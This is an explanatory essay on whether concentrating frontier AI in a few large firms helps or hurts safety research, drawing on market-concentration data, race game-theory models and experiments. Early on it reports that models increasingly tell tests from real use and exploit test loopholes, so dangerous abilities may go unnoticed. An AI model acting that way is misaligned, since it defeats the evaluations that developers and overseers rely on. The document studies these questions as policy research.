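# Does concentrating frontier AI in a few giant firms help or hurt safety research?

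## What the question asks, and how concentrated frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these models write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of very large companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same companies do much of the research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. People who study AI policy disagree about whether this arrangement is good. Some think that only giant firms can afford the research, and that a few of them will rush less than many competitors would. Others think that these firms are poor judges of their own products and that their research approaches are too similar.

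Part of the trouble is that both halves of the question are vague. "Concentration" can mean several things, and so can "helping" safety research.

### What counts as safety research, and as helping it

Safety research is work to understand, measure or reduce the harm AI systems may do. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model from its internal computations), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and the study of systems already in use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which run from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. Companies have a commercial reason to work on some of these risks.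 Customers who notice unreliable answers may leave, but they are much less likely to switch supplier because of effects on the labour market.

The simplest measure of help to safety research is amount, which includes money, researchers, computing power and finished studies. A second measure is quality. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Under those conditions, a company could double its testing and learn very little more. A third measure is the range of approaches, which matters because nobody knows which methods will keep working as models improve. The fourth is openness, meaning whether other people can read the research, check it and build on it.

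The last yardstick is use in real products, since a safety technique protects people only if it is used. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. A framework counts as use only once it changes how a company trains, tests or releases a model.

These measures can conflict. A single dominant company might outspend everyone on safety research, put each new method into its products within a month, and publish nothing. It would do well on amount and use but fail on openness, and outsiders couldn't judge the quality of its research.

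### Four meanings of concentration

The size of each firm is the most visible aspect of this concentration. Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $23.3 billion, according to its filing with the US securities regulator (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). A firm of that size can pay for safety experiments that no university could run, but it also depends heavily on the success of its next product.

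The number of rival firms is separate from their size, since a market can have two giants or ten. The number affects how hard firms race, meaning how much safety effort they give up for speed because they benefit from being first. It also determines how many independent teams choose what to study.

The leader's margin is how far the best developer is ahead of the next. A firm two years ahead could stop for six months to look into a worrying result and still be in front afterwards, but a firm two weeks ahead could not, even if it had only one rival.

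Finally, firms can become more or less secretive without any change in the market's structure, and a monopolist might publish more than any of ten competitors would. Frontier developers are currently fairly secretive even about basic quantities. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips of a standard type. If outsiders cannot estimate a laboratory's total computing power to within a factor of two, they will struggle to say what share of it goes to safety.

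A merger between the second- and third-placed developers would leave one fewer rival and create a larger firm, but it might also narrow the gap to the leader. The effect on safety research would depend on which of these changes mattered most.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from near zero in a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 under a monopoly. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400.

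The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A market of five equal firms, with an index of 2,000, would qualify, but one of six, at 1,667, would not. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept these guidelines.

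AI is probably above the threshold, though the figures are poor. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* put the mid-2025 shares of business use at 32 per cent for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI, 20 for Google, 9 for Meta and 1 for the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The squares of those shares add up to 2,131 points, and the missing 13 per cent could add at most 169. But a survey of 100 executives by a16z, another venture capital firm, gave OpenAI about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models, which contributes 3,136 points by itself. The top company in each survey was one its sponsor had invested in. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and, as The Decoder noted in January 2026, a16z is an investor in OpenAI.

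Measured concentration also depends on which companies count as one firm. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) cites 2023 figures in which ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold services built on OpenAI's models, had 30 per cent. OpenAI and Microsoft together add 2,421 points to the index if counted as two firms and 4,761 if counted as one.

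Even a perfect concentration index would measure only the number and relative size of firms. It would not measure how far ahead the leading firm was or whether firms published their safety work.

### Why the frontier concentrates

Vipra and Korinek argue that the most capable part of the market tends towards a few producers, perhaps even one, because of the way costs work and because talent and data are scarce. Training a general model is a large fixed cost, which a developer pays before serving any customers. Adapting the model to a particular trade costs much less, and answering each query costs less again. The average cost per query therefore falls as sales grow, an effect called economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a company need not build a separate system for each. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition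 behind the frontier.

This account is partly out of date. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and half for serving users. Serving a billion people is expensive, so the costs that grow with sales are larger than the account suggests. But research and training are still an enormous fixed cost that a new entrant has to fund.

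The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. The cost has doubled each year, which is slower than the tripling that Vipra and Korinek took from earlier data. But final runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

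Total spending has risen much faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. A data centre drawing one gigawatt, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

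Ties to chip makers and cloud companies also concentrate frontier AI, making its developers less independent than a list of their names suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computers and has invested in it.

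High costs have kept the group of frontier firms small, but they haven't produced a monopoly, and the firms in the group have changed. In early 2024 Vipra and Korinek placed only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier. Their table of test scores ranked Anthropic sixth, behind Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese firm 01.AI. Anthropic is now one of the leaders.

Some researchers doubt that concentration has to continue. In an October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen describe nearly thirty working alternatives, including systems, institutions and standards. However, they found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, and those are the layers that matter most here.

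### The field in late 2026

Five American developers use computing power on the frontier scale. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, are these:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
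| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at that time, and that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent. If these five were the whole market, the index would be about 2,220, not far above the figure for five equal firms.

The leader is only slightly ahead of other American developers. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. In its May 2026 data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, with margins of error wider than the gaps between them.

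The developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study, trail them. Most of the strongest are Chinese (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba). In May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber abilities in October and about seven for a test of visual reasoning. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber. Western companies also release open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, with restrictions on use, in April 2026. On Epoch AI's capability score, gpt-oss-120b reached about 141, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a closed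 model that OpenAI released two days later.

Followers stay close to the leader while spending far less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over one-year periods, a few per cent of OpenAI's figure. Denain and Wu plausibly suggest that the leader pays to find out what works, and others can then skip the failed experiments. Followers also pick up ideas from papers and rumours, and can train on a stronger model's answers. If this explanation is right, followers should put a larger share of their budget into final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax does, at 23 per cent, but Z.ai's 12 per cent is close to OpenAI's share, so data from these three companies can't settle whether the explanation is right.

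How concentrated the field looks depends on what one measures. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in July 2026 Chinese companies held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so published scores understate their lead by an amount outsiders cannot determine.

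### The case on each side

Those who think concentration helps argue that much safety research needs the newest models and large experiments, which only a few firms can afford. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can also get a method into the product quickly. With fewer rivals, a firm should have less fear of losing everything by pausing. On this view, a larger firm also has better incentives. When many firms compete, part of the risk each creates by hurrying falls on the others (a hazard externality), and part of the benefit of its safety work goes to rivals who didn't pay for it. A firm with most of the market bears more of the harm and keeps more of the benefit. The Brookings Institution's summary of Vipra and Korinek's working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models* allows for this possibility. Concentration also means that a government or rival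 seeking a safety agreement has fewer parties to persuade.

The opposing case is that money and time do little good if the wrong people decide how to use them. A few firms choose which questions to study, and each has reason to avoid results that would delay a launch or embarrass it. Outside researchers need the firms' permission to look closely, and a critic who falls out with one firm has few others to turn to. Fewer firms probably means fewer approaches, so a mistaken assumption can spread through the whole field with no one in a position to notice it. The same working paper warns that relying on a small set of models across the economy creates shared weaknesses, and that firms may gain influence over their regulators. Two companies can also race as hard as ten if each expects the winner to take everything. A firm with no serious rival has less to gain from showing customers that its product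 is safer.

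## Models of racing firms, and games that test them

Game theory can test the claim that firms rush more when they have more rivals. A modeller writes down what each firm can choose and what it gains from each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. Solving the same game with one more firm shows whether the outcome gets safer or more dangerous. Most people who have modelled AI races find that it gets more dangerous, but they also assume that a disaster hurts every firm, whoever causes it. Under a different assumption about which firms a disaster hurts, competition can push firms to spend more on safety.

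### More teams, less safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

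A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Consider a team that trims its safety level slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost comes only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Gain and cost balance at

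s = μ/(en).

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so its own carelessness rarely harms it, but skimping on safety improves its chance of winning as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Because e and n appear in the formula only as a product, halving the enmity between teams (how much they mind losing to each other) reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. If μ is at least en, meaning that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, every team takes full precautions.

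The result can change when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take risks that strong teams have less need to take. Adding teams lowers the risk of disaster by making a strong winner more likely, but raises it by increasing competition. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the formula for this case gives a chance of disaster that rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five. With μ at 5, the chance falls from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. In this example, extra competitors reduce the risk only where it was already fairly low.

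If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. Adding teams raises the risk again, but in this version only because the runner-up is usually closer behind. With μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out the teams' money and computing power. The teams decide once, simultaneously, and can be safer only by going slower. The model therefore cannot show whether a rich firm would buy more safety research than a poor one. It also assumes that a disaster affects all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

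### Racing for a prize nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, the industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, more goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up.

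They also identify a critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a safe win is worth 60 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and whoever wins has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, but a firm that sits out while a rival wins can expect to lose 40. So each firm would rather win than let a rival win, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built the system. A monopolist facing the same odds could choose not to build it.

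The effect of bigger budgets on safety depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can pay for both speed and safety. Past the critical size, more resources raise the risk. This partly supports the idea that giant firms are good for safety research, since their wealth can help when there are few of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for consolidation in some circumstances. They also see one for a cautious publicly funded project, which would add a competitor but could still lower the risk by leading private firms to take more care.

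The weak point is the assumption of a fixed pool of resources. It is reasonable when a large company is broken up, because the same staff and computers end up in smaller units, but much less so when a new laboratory enters, because newcomers usually bring their own investors' money. Anthropic, for example, did not take its present budget from OpenAI and Google.

### The hurdle for one more month

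Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the fixed pool and lets each lab keep its own computing power when others join. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps that share constant. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

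The hazard is the rate of catastrophe at each moment. It is higher when AI models are more capable and when their capability is rising fast. Safety research gradually accumulates knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later stage, and in the baseline a year of research cuts it by almost two-thirds. Delay therefore usually improves safety, although it also means more months spent with dangerous systems around. The "value of a month" is the net reduction in total hazard over the period if arrival comes one month later.

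A lab accepts another month of delay only if its value clears a hurdle. For N labs the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month, which accounts for money being worth less later than now. If all the labs had to follow one common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would equal r.

Multiplying r by N accounts for the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss, which is one Nth of the total. A month of delay therefore has to be N times as valuable before the lab will wait. With three labs, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent.

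The last term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. κ, set at 0.075 a month, is how much a head start improves a lab's odds. A one-year lead multiplies the odds against any one rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third. N − 1 is the number of rivals it can take the prize from. π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 0.5, and the other half goes to the labs whether they win or not. For three labs the term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent a month.

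Adding 0.75 and 7.5 gives 8.25, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the 8.3 per cent comes from the hope of beating the others.

A new lab raises N and N − 1. It also lowers π, because one more firm now has a guaranteed stake, but the product (N − 1)π still goes up. These are the results in the baseline scenario:

| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power on capability research | Length of period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
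|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. Even a market with two labs, which is more concentrated than today's, would keep most of the risk from racing.

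The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. Gan also tries giving each lab a fixed hazard of its own. The contest term then peaks at three labs, so adding a fourth can lead each lab to do less capability research. A lab no longer ignores more of its own hazard as the field grows, and the prize's share of the total keeps shrinking. The overall risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, because there are more labs where something can go wrong.

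### How much rests on the inputs

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 per cent research share is another assumption, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would pick exactly that share. Because the hard race was an input, the model isn't evidence that labs race hard. It does show that impatience and the hazard externality alone would not produce a hard race.

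The result is much weaker if the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50 per cent research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but these are not forecasts for a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher.

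A more serious limit for studying safety research is that the model holds safety effort fixed, so a lab cannot hire or fire safety researchers in response to a new competitor. Letting labs choose their safety effort would not help much without other changes to the model, because they earn nothing from the computing power they use to serve customers and would move it to safety.

In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when someone else raises the level of safety. If a regulator forced every lab to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, racing labs would raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4 per cent. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old speed, but because they go faster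 it falls only to 66. Across the improvements tested, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. If real labs behave at all like this, they use some of the gains from safety research to go faster.

One careful lab changes less than one might hope. If one of the three cuts capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe is 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed and does not slow the race in the model.

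### What rivals can see

Having fewer labs would reduce the pressure to race, and so would ending the secrecy between them. Gan shows that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. The contest term would disappear because no lab could get ahead. The externality would disappear too, because each finding would bring every lab's arrival forward and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would weigh all of the added hazard.

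This result depends on labs publishing everything immediately. If a lab delays publishing a discovery, it gains a head start, and private research on the side restarts the race. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. The leading developers are far from this level of openness, since they keep their strongest models unreleased. The result still matters for the argument about concentration because several labs need not race, and in this model five labs that publish everything are less dangerous than two secretive ones.

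Secrecy also matters in two papers on pairs of firms. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm advances a technology until it decides to stop for good. Going further raises the firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh prove that competition always takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they prove there is also an upper limit. A firm can stop safely at that limit because its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. In the special case where a rival's progress does not change the percentage gain from a firm's own, two firms that can see each other stop go exactly as far as a monopolist would.

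This breaks down if a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, because there are then equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also race to the end when each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops. At middling levels of trust, faster monitoring can backfire, since a firm that would soon learn of its rival's stop has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

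In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and danger begins when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is slight, the firms race. If it is severe, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, even without an agreement or regulator. At levels of danger in between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly pushes ahead can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

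In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. That fits poorly with the scenario in which labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. But the restrained firms in the model also move faster when safety research goes well, because they advance only as fast as safety does.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can do little except cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so one can respond to another's restraint by holding back too. Their set-up seems closer to an industry whose members repeatedly release AI models.

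### When the firm at fault pays

Unlike a shared catastrophe, most AI failures mainly harm the people involved. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) covers these smaller failures and leaves out catastrophic risk. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation but not its competitors'.

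In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Accidents cost the firms money. Tsoy finds that each competing firm generally spends more on safety than would maximise the supply chain's joint profits.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales but the industry as a whole does not, so each firm has a stronger incentive to cut accident costs than joint profit would justify. By Tsoy's formulas, when products are moderately alike (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means interchangeable), the incentive is a third stronger than joint profit would justify with two firms, and more than twice as strong with five.

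Competing firms each spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize joint profit, but each firm's spending falls as more firms join, because each has smaller sales and less profit to protect. Even the higher spending under competition may be too little, since joint profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider's incentive is different because its safety training improves the product of every firm it serves, so the return grows with the number of customers. But its negotiated fees recover only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. With enough customers, it invests so much that the firms stop doing their own safety training. As more firms join, each product first becomes less safe because the firms spend less on safety, then becomes safer as the provider spends more.

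The frontier developer is the only provider in this supply chain, so Tsoy's result is about competition among travel agencies, not among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would apply to frontier developers only to the extent that their customers can tell whose model failed and switch to another. That is plausible when a model gives unreliable answers or false advice, much less plausible when it helps someone attack a third party, and impossible after a catastrophe that leaves no customers.

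### Race games played by people and by AI models

All of this is theory, and people often behave differently from the players in economists' models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play for money as rival companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 338 people, 44 per cent of them from South Africa.

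In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both played Safe, and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who played Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. A race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

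With the maximum risk at 90 per cent, a player does better by matching a rival who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can expect 59 points from always playing Safe but only about 12 from always playing Unsafe, because the winnings usually vanish. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, the expected scores are 5.4 points for always playing Safe and 6.8 for always playing Unsafe.

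Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

The findings that gave the paper its title came from looking through the data afterwards. The clearest is that players copied each other. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by 80 to 90 per cent, other things being equal. The evidence on falling behind is weaker and does not establish that it drives unsafe development. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After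 a player's own unsafe move, the relationship weakened or reversed.

The experiment also doesn't test the main point of the race models. Each player always had exactly one rival, so the results can't show what happens when a market gets more crowded. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm that one firm's risk-taking can do to others.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran races with more than two players, but the players were AI models. They first had seven models play the two-player game. The share of Unsafe plays over the first five rounds was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for humans. People also differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

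In races of three to five players, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the group. A player's position in the race affected how often some models played Unsafe, but not all. GPT-5-nano, with no assigned character, played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When its instructions described a bold, risk-taking executive, the order reversed, with 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for players in last place. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of position.

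The models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. That is a small model, and stronger ones would probably do better. Even so, how a language model plays a short game is weak evidence about how a company's board would act with billions of dollars at stake. An experiment with human players that varied the number of rivals and made disasters hit everyone would be a much better test, and it would not be hard to run.

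### Effort, speed and ideas

The race models give a reason to expect that having fewer firms would reduce haste and leave more time for safety research, provided that harm is shared and the firms can't observe or bind each other. But all of them represent safety as an amount, whether a level between 0 and 1, a share of a budget, a quantity of training data, or a button on a screen. A firm in these models can only choose how much safety work to do. The models leave out the possibility that it works on the wrong problem, judges its own product too leniently, or gets stuck on a method that will fail with the next generation of AI.

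For the same reason, adding a lab to these models nearly always makes the outcome worse. The extra lab is another source of danger and another competitor for the prize, and it never contributes an idea that the others had missed. If several independent teams are more likely to find something that works, that is a benefit of having more labs, but the race models have no term for it.

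## Patent, product and survey data on how large and small firms innovate

Economists have long disagreed about which kinds of firm produce the most new ideas. In 1942 Joseph Schumpeter proposed that large, monopolistic firms were the main source of technological progress. Such a firm can pay for research from its profits, and it already has the factories, customers and brand it needs to make money from the results. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist may have less reason to invent a better product, because the new product would mostly take sales from its existing one.

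Suppose a monopolist earns $80 million from its current product and could earn $100 million from a better one that costs $50 million to develop. The better product would add only $20 million, so the monopolist doesn't develop it. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain the full $100 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is weaker if the monopolist expects a newcomer to develop the product anyway, because it must then choose between earning $100 million and losing the market.

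For AI safety, Arrow's argument matters most for methods that would make a firm's existing technology obsolete. A new kind of model that is much easier to inspect, but can't be trained with the firm's current methods, would compete with the chatbot the firm already sells, whereas a filter that screens the chatbot's answers would add to it. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so they are willing to retire products, but they may be less willing to give up the methods, skills and computing systems those products share.

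Schumpeter and Arrow both wrote about market power, but much of the later research is about firm size. The two differ because a large firm can face fierce competition and a small one can be the only seller in its niche.

### Competition and patenting

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), the best-known study of market power, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. It averaged the firms' patents for each industry and year, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It measured competition by profit margins. A score of 1 means that firms make no profit beyond the cost of their capital, as under perfect competition, and 0.9 means that this profit is 10 per cent of sales.

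Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, then fell. Aghion and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how close firms are technologically. When rivals are level, competition cuts the profits of a firm that doesn't innovate, so it has a strong reason to innovate. A firm far behind earns little anyway, and competition reduces what it could earn by catching up, so it is more likely to give up. As competition increases, more industries have a clear leader and followers, and the discouraging effect on followers outweighs the incentive for level rivals.

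A firm that innovates can also drive out its rivals, so innovation might affect competition rather than the reverse. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, including the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found much the same inverted U. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they again found an inverted U, but it was not statistically significant, partly because few British firms had to report their research spending before 1990.

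Later work makes the curve look less like a general law. The original analysis relied mainly on a quadratic, which cannot level off without turning down. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, fitted a more flexible curve to the same data and still found, with over 99 per cent probability, that patenting rises and then falls, but only if all the industries are assumed to share one curve. Gelman also doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition, and in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) reports being baffled by how many patents the furniture industry had.

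Data from other countries don't settle the matter. Hashmi (2013), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between the two among American manufacturers, using exchange rates as an outside source of changes in competition. Hashmi suggests that British rivals were closer to each other technologically than American ones. A third paper titled *Competition and Innovation*, on Japanese data from 1964 to 2006, reproduces the inverted U but finds it fragile when the slope is allowed to differ between decades or industries.

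The leading American AI developers are nearly level, so on this theory competition should push them to innovate quickly. But the theory is about innovation that raises profits, which for a frontier developer mostly means more capable models. In the race models, that same pressure is the source of danger. Even a reliable inverted U would therefore show how competition affects the speed of progress, but not how it affects safety research.

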